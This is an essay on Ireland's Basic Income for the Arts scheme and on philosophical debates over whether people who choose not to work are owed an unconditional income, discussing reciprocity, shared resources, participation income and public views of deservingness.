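In October 2025 the Irish government announced that it would make its basic income scheme for artists permanent, though each artist's payments will be temporary. A new group of 2,000 artists will receive €325 a week for three years, followed by a three-month taper, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme* (2026). An artist can receive the payments for only three years in any six. Under the published dates, someone selected in 2026 cannot apply again until the round that starts in 2034.

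Applicants must submit three proofs that they are professional artists, at least two of them from Irish organisations. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* lists what counts:

- public money, such as an Arts Council bursary or a local authority grant
- private income, such as royalties, a contract for creative work or a tax return showing creative earnings
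- recognition, such as representation by a gallery or agent, a published credit, a press review or a place in a curated exhibition
- professional membership of certain artists' organisations
- spending on the work, such as studio rent or a musical instrument.

Most of these must date from the last three years. Amateur and community-led exhibitions do not count. Officials will also reject anyone who used AI to fill in the form or generate a proof, but the guidelines do not mention artists who use AI to make their art. Up to 100 places go to recent graduates, who need only a relevant degree and a declaration that they intend to work professionally.

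Applicants cannot submit a portfolio as proof, and officials never have to judge the quality of the work, a job the BKR gave to its committees. The scheme does not choose among eligible artists on merit. However, many of the proofs that make them eligible reflect someone else's opinion of their merit or market value, such as a gallery that chose the painter, a publisher that accepted the book or a grants panel that liked the proposal.

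The department chooses the final recipients by lottery, which it calls the fairest method when it can't fund everyone because each eligible applicant has the same chance and there is less human bias. Joe Cooney, a member of parliament for rural Clare, disagreed, arguing that rural artists have fewer professional networks and opportunities and that a fair process does not guarantee a fair outcome (Flynn, 2026, *Cooney presses Minister on protecting Clare’s creative community*). His argument applies even more strongly to the proof applicants must provide, because a painter in a remote village has to find a gallery, just as one in Dublin does, before the lottery can give them equal chances.

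Successful applicants must prove their eligibility again every year. They must also be able to back up their survey answers, so a novelist who reports having written a chapter may have to show evidence of it. Anyone who fails can lose the payment and may have to repay what they have received.

More than 10,000 people applied for 2,000 places. The department had cleared only 780 applicants by mid-October 2026 and notified another 450 in November, according to Loughlin (2026), in *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’*. By early December it had selected 1,247, according to Baker. Of 166 appeals against rejection, it had refused 150 and was still considering 16. Applicants can appeal only against the process, and failing to upload enough evidence is not a ground for appeal.

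The department will fill the remaining places after it decides the appeals. Some artists will not be paid until 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026), and rejected applicants have called the process "maddening" and lacking in transparency. The guidelines provide for payments to be backdated to September 2026, but this does not help artists pay their rent while they wait.

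### Three applicants

According to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* (2026), a set of answers to common questions, an amateur who paints in her spare time and sells at local markets is not eligible, and neither is someone drafting a first book. But the accepted proofs make this boundary less firm. They include studio rent and a tax return showing creative earnings of any amount. A market painter who declared her sales, rented a studio and got a review in a local newspaper might have three proofs without painting any better or more often.

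Caring for someone unpaid does not help an artist qualify, so a carer who paints must produce the same three proofs as any other applicant. If she stopped exhibiting four years ago to look after her father, her earlier shows are too old to count. If she does get a place while receiving Carer's Allowance, an Irish means-tested benefit, the payment would probably not affect her allowance, because the means test ignores the first €625 of a single person's weekly income. Her working hours might affect it, because she has to register as self-employed and people on Carer's Allowance cannot work more than 18.5 hours a week. If she responded to the payment by working 11 more hours a week, as the pilot's recipients did, she could lose the allowance.

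Established novelists have the easiest application, since a recent book from a recognised publisher, a royalty statement and full membership of the Irish Writers Union would be enough. The scheme has no means test, so a bestselling author has the same chance in the draw as one with little income. The main exception is for members of Aosdána, a state-supported association of artists, who already receive its stipend. Established novelists probably needed the money more while writing their first book, but they would not have qualified then.

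Under Ireland's test, a painter who has never sold a canvas could qualify, since exhibitions, studio rent and membership of a professional body all count as proof and require no sales. A market test would be harder for that painter to pass. Ireland's test is less favourable to an illustrator whom publishers have stopped hiring. Her contracts for book covers from the last three years could help her this time, but they will be too old by the next round.

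### A payment without conditions for people who meet them

Artists can spend the money on anything and keep their other earnings, and the state does not choose their subjects or claim their works. The payment is unconditional in these respects, but artists must qualify to receive it, and the annual checks mean that they must remain professional artists to keep it. A recipient who gave up art to care for a parent could lose the payment.

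This makes the scheme closer to a participation income for a single occupation than to a UBI. The government agrees that it is not a UBI and calls it a "sectoral intervention". The Government of Ireland's *Minister O’Donovan publishes Guidelines for the New Basic Income for the Arts* (2026) lists recognising what artists contribute to society as one of the scheme's objectives.

### Does paying artists help the case for paying everyone?

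Supporters of a UBI can treat artists as the hard case, because the value of an experimental poet is easier to doubt than that of a nurse or a farmer. If the public will pay the poet without telling her what to write, and she then works more, it is harder to insist that everyone else prove their usefulness first. Basic income campaigners in Ireland have therefore backed the scheme and tried to widen it. In a letter published by BIEN (2025), they asked the government to pay all arts workers throughout their careers and to recover money from the better-off through taxes rather than means tests. Paying just the 8,209 eligible applicants to the pilot would have cost about €139 million a year.

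ZNetwork also offers the opposite reading, that an artist-only payment merely adds one occupation to those that justify an income. *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help*, a commentary from King's College London, notes that some people object to favouring artists over other workers in as much need. It predicts that the permanent scheme will bring pressure to include other sectors. That could help many people, but workers in each sector would have to make their own case, and the surfer and the woman too ill to work do not belong to a sector. The commentary also cites a 2019 estimate that a basic income for every adult resident would cost €41 billion a year, so success with 2,000 artists does little to show that a country could afford to pay everyone.

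Artists have chosen badly paid work that they want to do more of, so it is not surprising that they did more of it when they could afford to. The same payment might lead a warehouse worker to cut her hours, and we can't tell from an experiment on artists whether it would. Experiments with broader groups are much better evidence.

So far, events in Ireland fit the second reading better. Baker, who supports basic income, observes that a successful pilot has led to a programme that is more restrictive and bureaucratic, and just as temporary for participants. Paying artists is popular, but that has not yet led Ireland to loosen the entry test, let alone remove it.

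In the government's public consultation in August and September 2025, 97% of more than 17,000 respondents wanted to make the scheme permanent, according to the Government of Ireland's *Public consultation confirms overwhelming support for making Basic Income for the Arts*. The respondents were not a representative sample, since anyone could take part and just over half were artists, including 1,459 people already receiving the money.

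Forty-seven percent of respondents thought the state should select recipients by economic need, 38% by track record or artistic merit, and 14% by random draw. The government kept the random draw, the least popular method. A lottery is difficult to defend if the payment is a reward for merit or a response to need, because one of two equally good or equally poor artists can receive about €50,000 more than the other over three years. It makes more sense for rationing a payment to which every eligible artist has an equal claim.

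The question began "Once eligibility has been established", so respondents were choosing only among artists. The large vote for need therefore does not show support for a wider right to an income. Respondents had no option to give the money to the poorest people in Ireland regardless of occupation.

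## The objection that those who share in output should contribute to it

Most people who think that able adults should work for a living object to those who could help produce what everyone lives on but choose not to, and take a share anyway. They do not care whether the work is creative, so a bus driver satisfies them as well as a novelist does. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Sticker (2025) quotes in *Kant on Being a Useful Member of the World*, called it unfair for able-bodied people to "live off the labour of others".

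The reciprocity objection is a much stronger argument for a contribution test than the argument from creativity, because people don't need talent to meet the requirement to contribute, and better image generators don't weaken the objection.

### Reward and fair return

People who defend contribution tests often conflate desert and reciprocity. Desert is about reward, while reciprocity is about making a fair return for benefits received. Suppose four friends live and eat together. If dinner were a reward for cooking, the best cook would get the largest portion and the worst might go hungry. If the friends only want reciprocity, everyone gets the same portion and the worst cook contributes by washing up.

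Judging what people deserve therefore requires a measure of how good or valuable each contribution was. Widerquist gives an example that counts against using wages as that measure. A rich man falls off a pier, and a bystander agrees to throw him a rope in return for his entire fortune. The rope is worth that much to a drowning man, so the bystander has been paid the full value of what he supplied, yet hardly anyone would say that he deserved it. The price was high because the buyer was desperate. Wages also depend partly on desperation, but it usually lowers them because the worker, who is the seller, is usually the desperate one.

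Another problem is that rewarding people by the value of their output rewards natural talent, which is a matter of luck. Stuart White's version of reciprocity avoids this by asking people only to do their bit, which he measures roughly in hours of useful work. The work must be useful to someone, but it need not be brilliant or find a buyer. For example, a volunteer who spends a day driving pensioners to hospital has done her bit for that day.

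### Counting leisure as income

John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He compared people by an index of "primary goods", such as income and rights, which people need whatever their aims in life. In 1974 the economist Richard Musgrave objected that this would favour people who preferred leisure to earning, since their low incomes would make them count as badly off. Rawls replied that the index could include leisure, and in 1988 he applied the idea to surfers.

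In a later text, reprinted in the anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues 2013), Rawls argues that a surfer who never works has no claim on public funds and must find some way to support himself. Rawls includes leisure in his index of how well off people are. If a standard working day is eight hours, a worker has sixteen hours of leisure and the surfer has twenty-four. Rawls counts the eight extra hours as equal to everything on the index that the least advantaged workers have. For example, if those workers earn $80 a day and income is the only other thing on the index, the surfer's extra hours count as $80, so he is no worse off than they are.

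Free time does not feed the surfer, but Rawls thinks he could have exchanged it for a wage. This is true only if jobs are available, so Rawls says society must make sure that opportunities for fruitful work are generally available. An unemployed person's free time is not leisure in the relevant sense, and the availability of work matters more if automation removes jobs. The argument also does not apply to people who are too ill to work, because Rawls assumes throughout that he is discussing people who can cooperate normally over a whole life.

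The philosopher Andrew Levine objects to putting a price on leisure. He argues that someone who can't afford a flat by the sea can make do with a house in the mountains, but for someone whose idea of a good life centres on idleness, a wage is no substitute for time. Levine thinks a state that claims to be neutral between ways of life should give idlers as fair a chance as everyone else, unless the cost is too high. He also notes that people in creative jobs cannot always say when they are working and when they are at leisure. Rawls's index creates this problem for a painter who has never sold a canvas, because she counts her eight hours at the easel as work and the tax office counts them as leisure.

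Levine's argument somewhat weakens Rawls's position, because Rawls's stipulated rate of exchange between hours and income is arbitrary. It is less effective against the reciprocity objection in general. White, for example, asks what the surfer owes the people who grow his food, without ever assigning a value to the surfer's leisure.

### Doing one's bit

White set out the exploitation objection in a 1997 article, also in Widerquist and colleagues' anthology. It has four premises and a conclusion.

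1. People who willingly enjoy the economic benefits of social cooperation owe the community a productive contribution in return, if they are able to make one.
2. In return for a decent minimum income, each person owes a decent minimum of useful activity, with less expected of people whose disabilities make work harder.
3. A substantial UBI would pay that minimum income to some people who could make this contribution and choose not to.
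4. Those people would be taking unfair advantage of everyone who does contribute, which is to say exploiting them.
5. So a substantial UBI is unjust, because it makes this exploitation possible.

White calls the second premise baseline reciprocity. It gives better results than a test of market value in most of the six cases. The carer passes if care counts as useful. The woman who is ill owes little or nothing. The illustrator has contributed for years and can continue to do so by looking for other work. The surfer fails, as White intends. The painter is harder to judge, because someone must first decide whether unsold pictures are useful.

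White objects only to a "substantial" unconditional income, one large enough to live on, because he thinks it would have to draw on what other people are producing now. He allows a small one paid out of natural resources, which no living person's cooperation produced.

The political theorist Brian Barry accepts the first four premises but resists the conclusion. He considers the surfers a drawback worth accepting. People on conditional benefits lose money when they take a job and break the rules when they clean a house for cash. They may also have to turn down a course because they must be "available for work" at any moment. An unconditional income ends these problems, which Barry regards as a decisive argument for paying one at subsistence level. His reply is good if there are few surfers and many people trapped by conditional benefits, but White's premises leave that factual question open.

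White's requirement that institutions first be reasonably just, set out in *The Civic Minimum* (2003), also limits the objection. In *Why Surfers Should Not Matter*, an essay in a student philosophy journal, Boncheva reports White's later discussion of people who can get only badly paid work in poor conditions because nobody gave them a decent education. White thinks that their obligation to contribute lapses, and that making benefits depend on work would leave them even worse off, since they could no longer refuse a bad offer. On this view, a government that wants to impose a work test should first look at the schools and jobs available to the people it would test.

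By 2006, White had gone further. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*, he examined four replies to his own objection and found three of them powerful in combination. One weighs the unfairness of paying idlers against other kinds of unfairness that a basic income would prevent. Another weighs the good and bad effects of a basic income on reciprocity, and the third appeals to inherited assets. He still thought there might be other reasons of justice for attaching conditions.

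### Whether the surfer can opt out

Suppose the surfer offers to give up his basic income for life if everyone stops telling him to get a job. If the only objection to basic income were that it tempts people to neglect a duty to contribute, his offer should answer it, since he would owe nothing if he took nothing.

Lister (2020) argues in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income* that the usual form of the objection faces a difficulty. A state can justify compulsory social insurance because private insurance markets often fail. But market failure does not justify the more generous support that egalitarians want, and people who expected to pay in more than they received could ask to leave that part of the system.

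Lister solves this by treating reciprocity as a limit on what others owe. On this view, my duty to help you or share fairly with you depends on your willingness to do the same for me. The surfer violates no duty by surfing, but he has no claim on other people's income while he is unwilling to contribute. This form of the objection also withstands the reply that nobody can owe nature or the dead a return for land and inherited wealth, because it requires only that the living have no duty to share with the surfer.

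It remains unclear how much the condition covers. Lister accepts that some duties of justice are unconditional, according to New Books Network's *Andrew Lister, "Justice and Reciprocity"*, a summary of his 2024 book. If the duty to keep people fed and housed is one of them, the surfer still gets food and housing and loses only his share of anything beyond that.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson ended up close to this position. Boncheva quotes her 1999 complaint that a guaranteed income indulges "the tastes of the lazy and irresponsible". Five years later, Anderson wanted even people who refuse reasonable paid work to keep enough benefits for health care, housing and adequate food. This bare minimum for the few who refuse is far less than an income for everybody, but anyone who accepts it has given up the rule that those who will not work shall not eat.

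### People who live on property

Widerquist complains that the work-or-starve rule spares heirs who have never worked, and he bases his reply to the exploitation objection on the same point. White divides society into workers, who pay, and recipients, who take. Widerquist instead groups people by the choices they have. He puts workers and benefit claimants in one group, because both must work or go without, and the owners of substantial property in another.

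Widerquist considers four ways to apply one rule to both those who own land and other external assets and those who don't. The state could tax away the whole return on these assets, so that their owners had to work too. It could give everyone else enough land to live on, require the owners to do forty hours of community service a week, or pay everyone an unconditional income. Widerquist thinks the first would be hard to do without damaging the market economy. Providing land would cost too much, and few city dwellers could farm it. Forced service for the rich would strike most people as draconian, so he is left with the unconditional income.

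Defenders of property sometimes answer that the heir does contribute, by providing capital for others to use. Widerquist distinguishes managing assets from owning them. Someone who decides how a factory should run is working, but an absentee owner can hire a manager and collect the profit. Widerquist argues that if letting others use one's property counts as cooperation, so does a poor person's acceptance of a system that has denied her an equal share of the land.

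The charge of inconsistency is fair against most existing welfare systems but weaker against White. Someone who thinks the surfer owes a contribution can think the heir owes one too, and can support a heavy inheritance tax. Widerquist gets from "test both or neither" to "test neither" by arguing that testing the heir is impractical or too harsh, but someone who disagrees can conclude that both should be tested.

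Widerquist also questions White's assumption that a UBI would make workers worse off, because people who leave the labour market make labour scarcer, which pushes wages up. With a basic income of $10,000 funded by a 40% tax on all earnings, and ignoring other taxes, someone who earns $30,000 would pay $12,000, receive $10,000 and lose $2,000. A pay rise of about 11% would make up for it. Someone who earns $100,000 would lose $30,000 and need a rise of 50%, which is not going to happen. Many modestly paid workers might therefore come out ahead, but well-paid ones would almost certainly lose, as Widerquist accepts. He answers that they too could stop working and live on the basic income, so they have no reason to envy those who do.

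Sticker sees two weaknesses in that last answer. First, the freedom to stop working means little if the tax base would collapse once enough people used it. Second, some people work hard because they think they owe it to others, not because they prefer a life of work. A nurse who stays on the ward out of duty, for example, gets little comfort from hearing that she could have stopped.

### Unpaid care

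A test based on paid work seriously misjudges unpaid carers by counting them as economically inactive. Widerquist notes that this definition of work includes looking after someone else's children but not one's own. If two parents looked after each other's children for the same wage, both would count as employed.

The feminist political theorist Carole Pateman observes that writers on free-riding focus on surfers and overlook the household, where men have long lived partly off women's unpaid work. Anderson opposes supporting surfers who choose not to work, but she counts caring for dependants as participation in production, and White also accepts care as a contribution. Very few philosophers now defend a contribution test that carers would fail.

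This is a strong argument against measuring contribution by market value, but it may not help the case for an unconditional income. Krebs (2000), in *Why Mothers Should Be Fed*, accuses Philippe Van Parijs, the best-known philosophical defender of UBI, of selling out the right to have family work recognised as work. The accusation is understandable, since a UBI would pay the carer and the surfer the same. Someone who thinks that care is a contribution might reasonably want the state to pay for it as care, with a wage and a pension. Krebs does not reject an unconditional income, but she would defend it on humanitarian grounds, which do not depend on treating caring and surfing alike.

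### A duty without enforcement

Sticker agrees with White that the surfer is doing something wrong, but also agrees with Van Parijs that he should get the money. Immanuel Kant held that each person has a duty to be "a useful member of the world". Sticker classes this as an ethical duty. The state may enforce duties of right, but not ethical duties. An ethical duty requires people to adopt an aim, and nobody can force another person to do that, because threats produce only the outward behaviour.

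The duty also leaves people free to choose how to fulfil it. The surfer could take a useful job, do the shopping for neighbours who have trouble walking, or teach others to surf. No particular neighbour has a right to his help, so the state could not compel it on anyone's behalf. His friends would be right to tell him that he ought to do something for other people, but the benefits office should keep paying him.

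Sticker adds that an unconditional income would make the duty easier to fulfil. Claimants who must take any available job may end up doing useless or harmful work. With a secure income, they could refuse it or do unpaid work that somebody needs instead. He admits that this is partly a question of fact, and that experiments have measured employment rather than usefulness.

The weak point is the idea that withholding a payment is a form of enforcement. Jailing idlers would be coercive, but declining to send them money is arguably just declining to give, particularly on Lister's view, where the surfer has no duty that could be enforced. The taxes that pay for his income are compulsory, so the worker may well ask why the state can force her to support him but cannot make that support depend on a few hours of help in return. Sticker can reply that cutting off someone's only means of buying food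 is coercive whatever the state calls it. This is plausible if the person has no other resources, but much less so if they could easily get a decent job right away.

### Participation income

Participation income is the obvious compromise. A. B. Atkinson gave a mainly political reason for it in a 1996 article. Basic income had supporters in every party but had come nowhere near becoming law. He thought its advocates would have to accept either a means test or conditions, and he chose conditions.

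Besides carers, students and volunteers, his list of those who qualify includes employees and the self-employed, people who are sick, disabled or past retirement age, and unemployed people who are available for work. He tested a version of the scheme on a model of British taxes and benefits and found that it could pay each qualifying adult about £18.25 a week in 1992 without raising income tax rates. If everyone left out changed their behaviour to qualify, the payment would fall to £17.75. The difference implies that only about 3% of adults would otherwise have failed the test.

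A test that excludes so few people may reassure voters that surfers get nothing, but officials have to check everybody to find the 3%. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton, whose critique Widerquist and colleagues also reprint, argue that a participation income cannot at once include many kinds of activity, enforce its conditions properly and stay cheap and unintrusive. Inspectors could visit carers and volunteers to check what they do, but this would be expensive and intrusive. Officials could instead count only activities that are easy to verify, such as jobs and enrolment on courses, but the scheme would then become an ordinary work test that leaves out the carers it was supposed to help. Or they could take people's word for it, in which case the payment would effectively be a UBI that people claim by filling in a form.

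Creative work is among the hardest kinds of work to verify under such a scheme. An employer can tell whether a cashier turned up, but nobody else can tell whether a novelist spent the morning writing or asleep, so counting hours relies on her honesty. Counting pages or pictures is now nearly worthless because an AI generator can produce a month's worth in minutes. Judging quality would require committees like the Dutch ones, and asking for contracts and exhibitions, like the Irish proofs, would exclude people who are starting out. The surfer could describe himself as a self-employed maker of surfing films who has not yet found an audience. This would be hard to disprove, and an official determined enough to do so would probably disqualify the painter too.

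Barry expected problems of this kind to push a participation income towards either abolition or a full UBI. De Wispelaere and Stirton warn that a government embarrassed by stories of cheating could just as easily tighten the rules.

Other compromises need less checking. White has proposed keeping conditional benefits but adding an unconditional income that each person could draw for a few years of their working life, with illustrative limits of £20,000 in total and £8,000 in any one year. At the maximum rate, the painter or the surfer could draw it for two and a half years without having to justify how they spent the time. In *Should parasites own a share of paradise?*, Allègre (2024) proposes paying a minimum income on the presumption that recipients are contributing, and imposing sanctions only when someone is plainly not. Most people would avoid inspections, though someone would still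 have to decide what counts as plainly not contributing.

### Whom the public thinks deserving

Surveys of attitudes to welfare suggest that Atkinson was right to worry about politics. According to the sociologist Wim van Oorschot, people judge claimants by five criteria: how much control they had over becoming poor, whether they are grateful and cooperative, whether they have contributed or will do so (reciprocity), how far they share the respondent's identity, and how great their need is. In a survey of 23 European countries around 2000, he found much the same ranking everywhere. People were most concerned about the elderly, then about the sick and disabled, then about the unemployed, and least about immigrants.

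The ill woman does very well by these standards because her need is great and she has no control over it. The carer and the illustrator should do well too. The surfer does badly on nearly every standard except, perhaps, identity. The heir never appears in such surveys because he does not apply for support.

People also judge others more harshly than themselves. In an American study that Sticker cites, 48% of respondents expected a basic income to increase unemployment, but only 21% said they would cut their own hours. Respondents may overestimate their own willingness to work or underestimate other people's, and the survey does not show which. Either way, if a government introduced a UBI, many voters would suspect others of abusing it.

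Such suspicions can end a programme. In 1994 Denmark began to offer paid leave from work for child-raising, for training, or for any purpose at all. The sociologists Claus Offe and Johan de Deken report that training leave had the best terms, partly because officials could easily check that the training was useful and was taking place. Leave for unspecified purposes paid 70% of the maximum unemployment benefit, and the employer had to hire a long-term unemployed person as a replacement. Although this gave an opening to someone who wanted one, critics attacked the leave as something for nothing, and the government phased it out by the end of March 1999.

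The political scientist Theda Skocpol finds the same pattern in the United States, where the most durable benefits, such as Social Security pensions, have been those the public saw as a return for service. Some countries pay child benefits and basic pensions without a contribution test, but these go to people who are not expected to work. An income for healthy adults of working age is more open to the objection because its recipients are expected to work.

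Allègre concludes that realistic institutions should take account of such a widely shared norm. This is sound advice for designing a scheme that has to survive several elections, because repeal would hurt people who had given up jobs to rely on the payments. But the norm of reciprocity needs a justification beyond its popularity. The same surveys record that people would rather help those who resemble them, and hardly any philosopher takes this as evidence that a country owes less to a hungry immigrant than to a hungry native.

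## The argument from shared resources: why a person who does not work may be owed a dividend

Some of the income that a rich society divides up each year is a return on land, minerals and other things that nobody living made. If everyone has an equal claim to those things, a surfer who receives the value of his share takes nothing that belongs to the workers, just as a shareholder can collect a dividend without having worked for the company. The reciprocity objection would then not apply to his share, because it depends on an unconditional income coming out of what other people have produced.

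### Paine's ground-rent

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), the revolutionary writer Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. Farmers improved the land, he wrote, and came to own both the improvement and the soil because nobody could separate the two. Paine thought they were entitled only to the improvement, so every owner of cultivated land owed the community a ground-rent for the land itself.

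Paine proposed to collect it when owners died. Heirs would pay 10% of what they inherited into a national fund, or about 20% if they were distant relatives or strangers. The fund would pay everyone £15 at the age of twenty-one, which Allègre puts at about two-thirds of an average year's wages in England, and £10 a year from the age of fifty. Starting from the prime minister's estimate of England's total wealth, Paine calculated that the fund would take in about £5.67 million a year and pay out £5.35 million.

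Rich and poor alike would get the money, because Paine saw it as compensation for a lost inheritance, "a right, and not a charity". He set aside the remaining £317,000 or so for blind and lame people under fifty. For that last payment he was relying on need as well as ownership, since a blind man of thirty has lost no more land than a sighted one and so is owed no more ground-rent.

Under Paine's plan, a healthy adult between twenty-one and fifty would have received no regular income. Thomas Spence, a more radical pamphleteer, mocked Paine for this caution. In Spence's plan, as Allègre describes it, each parish would own all the land and housing, pay its public expenses from the rents, and divide the remainder equally among its members, including infants. Allègre regards this as the first real proposal for a universal income.

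Paine proposed taxing money and goods as well as land, but for a different reason. He argued that nobody could get rich alone on an island, so people owe society part of whatever they accumulate beyond what their own hands produce. This is a weaker basis for paying the surfer, because land existed before anyone worked it, while other wealth comes from people working together. A defender of reciprocity can therefore ask what the surfer contributed to that wealth.

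### Crazy, Lazy and ten plots of land

Philippe Van Parijs used the idea to argue that surfers should be fed. His 1991 article, which Widerquist and colleagues reprint in shortened form, begins with a Hawaiian state senator who wanted to stop "welfare hippies" from living on public money near the beach and declared that there must be no parasites in paradise. Van Parijs thinks the senator was unfair to the hippies. He believes justice requires giving the people with the least "real freedom" as much of it as possible. Real freedom means having the resources to live however one wants.

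Stuart White reconstructs the argument of Van Parijs's 1995 book, *Real Freedom for All*, roughly as follows.

1. Everyone should have an equal opportunity to pursue their own idea of a good life.
2. So, among people of equal ability, each is entitled to an equal share of external assets.
3. So each is entitled to an unconditional income equal to the value of that share.
4. In at least some rich countries, this income would cover basic needs or come close.
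5. So everyone in those countries is entitled to an unconditional income at about that level.

In the third step, Van Parijs turns a share of land into an income by letting people trade. He imagines two people with the same talents. Crazy wants a high income and is happy to work for it, while Lazy would rather have free time.

Suppose Crazy and Lazy share an island of ten equally fertile plots, with five each, and a plot yields four units of food a year to whoever farms it. Crazy wants to farm eight plots and Lazy wants to farm two. If they cannot trade, Crazy is short of land while three of Lazy's plots lie idle. If they can, Crazy rents those three plots for one unit each, and Lazy receives three units without working.

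A government could get the same result with a basic income by charging one unit for every plot in use and dividing the ten units equally. Crazy would pay eight and get five back, while Lazy would pay two and get five back, so three units would still pass from her to him. Each person's five units are an unconditional income, and the rent on the land pays for all of it.

Lazy's three units come out of Crazy's harvest, but Van Parijs would not call them a gift from her, because she had no better claim than Lazy to the ground she grew them on. Crazy still gains a lot from her extra work, since she keeps nine of the twelve units that the three rented plots yield.

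Land and inheritances would fund only a small income today. Van Parijs estimated that official bequests and gifts in societies like his amounted to 10% to 15% of national income, and he expected a tax on them to collect far less because people would save less. If national income were $50,000 per person, even the full amount would be only $5,000 to $7,500 per person. By 1995 he thought a basic income from these sources would range "from the pathetically low to the frankly negligible". The fourth step therefore needs another source of money.

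### Jobs as assets

Van Parijs found that source in jobs. Employers often pay more than the wage at which everyone who wanted work could get it. They do so because hiring and training replacements is expensive, which gives existing staff bargaining power, and because people with a good job to lose are less likely to slack. The higher wage leaves some equally skilled people without work, so a job becomes a scarce asset, much like land.

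Suppose 100 people want 80 jobs that pay 30 a day, though the market would clear at a wage of 20. Each worker gets 10 a day more than it would take to fill the job. This extra 10 is an employment rent. The rents total 800 a day, or 8 for each of the 100 people.

Van Parijs would treat the jobs as he treated the land and give each person a tradable right to an equal share, here four-fifths of a job. Someone who wanted to work full time would buy another fifth for 2 and end up with 28. Someone who sold their whole share would receive 8 and have no job.

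Nobody could run an auction for every kind of job, so Van Parijs would settle for taxing wages. He accepts that some people would lose their jobs as a result, but he expects bargaining and employers' need to motivate staff to keep creating new rents. His argument doesn't require mass unemployment, because a cleaner who could do a receptionist's job and would take it at the going wage is also missing out on a rent. In his view, the people who take more than their share are those with attractive jobs, like himself and most of his readers, rather than surfers.

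Brian Barry accepts a basic income for other reasons but finds this one unconvincing. He argues that if it is unfair that some people hold well-paid jobs that others want and could do equally well, the others have a claim to compensation, but the surfer doesn't want a job. If 25 surfers joined the original 100 people in the example, each share would fall from 8 to 6.4, so the 20 people looking for work would lose money to people who were not.

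White objects that jobs, unlike land, exist only because people cooperate, and that a job is worth having because the wage gives access to what everyone produces together. He therefore counts employment rents as part of the social product and would share them only with people willing to contribute.

Van Parijs can reply that the lucky worker did nothing to earn the extra 10 either. That is a good answer to a worker who claims the whole rent, but it does not show that the surfer should have part of it, because White agrees that society should share the rent and disagrees only about who qualifies.

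A government might also be able to end the shortage of jobs. Thomas (2020), in *Full Employment, Unconditional Basic Income, and the Keynesian Critique of Rentier Capitalism*, wants the state to act as employer of last resort and offer work to anyone who cannot find it elsewhere. Van Parijs thinks that policies to boost employment favour people who like having a job, and that helping only the involuntarily unemployed would reward "an expensive taste for a scarce asset". It is hard to accept that someone who needs the wage to pay the rent has an expensive taste. The description is more reasonable once everyone has enough to live on, but the argument was supposed to show that everyone should have enough.

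Allègre agrees that employment rents are probably large enough to pay for a sufficient basic income, but he asks what the theory adds in practice. A tax on wages also falls on people whose pay contains little rent. Governments already justify income tax by people's ability to pay. That justification describes the tax more accurately and does not imply that the surfer owns part of anyone's job.

### Would Crazy be better off without Lazy?

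The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar objects to Van Parijs's argument even when it covers only land. In a 2009 book, also excerpted by Widerquist and colleagues, he gives a test for parasitism. One person is a parasite on another if he is better off than he would be without her and she is worse off than she would be without him. On the island of ten plots, Lazy meets both conditions.

| Arrangement | Crazy's food | Lazy's food |
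|---|---|---|
| Each alone on the island | 32 | 8 |
| Five plots each, no renting | 20 | 8 |
| Five plots each, renting allowed | 29 | 11 |
| Eight plots for Crazy and two for Lazy, no renting | 32 | 8 |

Crazy would rather rent than be limited to five plots, but only because the rule gave Lazy land he was never going to farm. The three spare plots would exist without Lazy, so he contributes little by letting Crazy use them. *In Company of the Funny Sunny Surfer off Malibu* (Van Donselaar, 2015) compares Lazy to someone who makes a nuisance of himself and then charges for stopping.

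Crazy and Lazy want ten plots between them and the island has ten, so land becomes scarce only when they divide it equally. Even with twelve plots, six each, Crazy would have to rent two from Lazy while another two lay unused. Van Donselaar would rather give each of them the land they want to farm and forbid renting, as in the last row of the table. Neither would then envy the other, since Lazy has no use for more plots if he can't rent them out.

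Allègre also points out that, oddly, Lazy can lose when the island has more land. With ten plots, he receives three units of rent. With twelve, he receives two, even if the price of a plot stays the same. With sixteen, Crazy's own share gives her all eight plots she wants, so Lazy receives nothing. He owns more land but may have to work more, because his income depended on land being scarce.

Van Parijs accepts that Crazy owes nothing if she uses no more than her equal share. Van Donselaar points out that this conflicts with Van Parijs's wish for the highest basic income a society can sustain. On the island of sixteen plots, a government could still tax Crazy's harvest and pay Lazy for years, but the argument from land would not justify any of those payments.

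Van Parijs's main reply is that equal freedom concerns what people could do, not just what they currently want to do. Lazy might decide next year to farm five plots, and giving him only two would make that harder. This is a good reason to keep the other three available to him, but a weaker reason to let him charge for them if he still doesn't want to farm them.

The parasitism test also helps supporters of basic income. If Crazy had arrived first, claimed all ten plots and charged Lazy one unit for each of the two he farmed, she would have 34 units, he would have 6, and she would be the parasite. Anyone who uses the test against the surfer must therefore use it against landlords who live on rent from land they would never farm, and perhaps against the heir, depending on where his dividends come from.

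The objection is also easier to make when the island has enough land to satisfy everyone. If a third person wanted four plots, total demand would be fourteen, more than the island has, and a rule that each person takes what they would have taken alone could not settle who gets less than they want. City land and good jobs are scarce in the same way. People who would use a share but cannot get one have a real complaint, and a payment might compensate them. The surfer would not use a share, so he still has to explain why he should receive the payment.

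Michael Howard, Karl Widerquist and Simon Birnbaum, who support basic income, have tried to defend the surfer's claim. As van Donselaar reports their argument, a person may value unspoiled land without wanting to farm it, and those who dig it up should compensate him. But this makes the payment depend on caring about nature, so a surfer who prefers the New York skyline would not qualify. Widerquist and Birnbaum also argue that people contribute passively by obeying the law. Van Donselaar compares this to asking for protection money. The surfer already benefits from the law's protection, as do people who obey the law and also work.

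A more promising reply appeals to neutrality between ways of life. Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, describes the view that it is illiberal to make people work for their share of "gift-like resources". If an uncle left his nieces equal legacies, few people would think the one who surfs should lose hers. But Birnbaum finds a tension in Van Parijs's position. Van Parijs wants society to promote a strong work ethic so that enough people work to pay for the income, but the more effective this pressure is, the less free people are to stop working. If society relaxes it, the scheme may depend on a few people doing necessary jobs that almost everyone dislikes equally.

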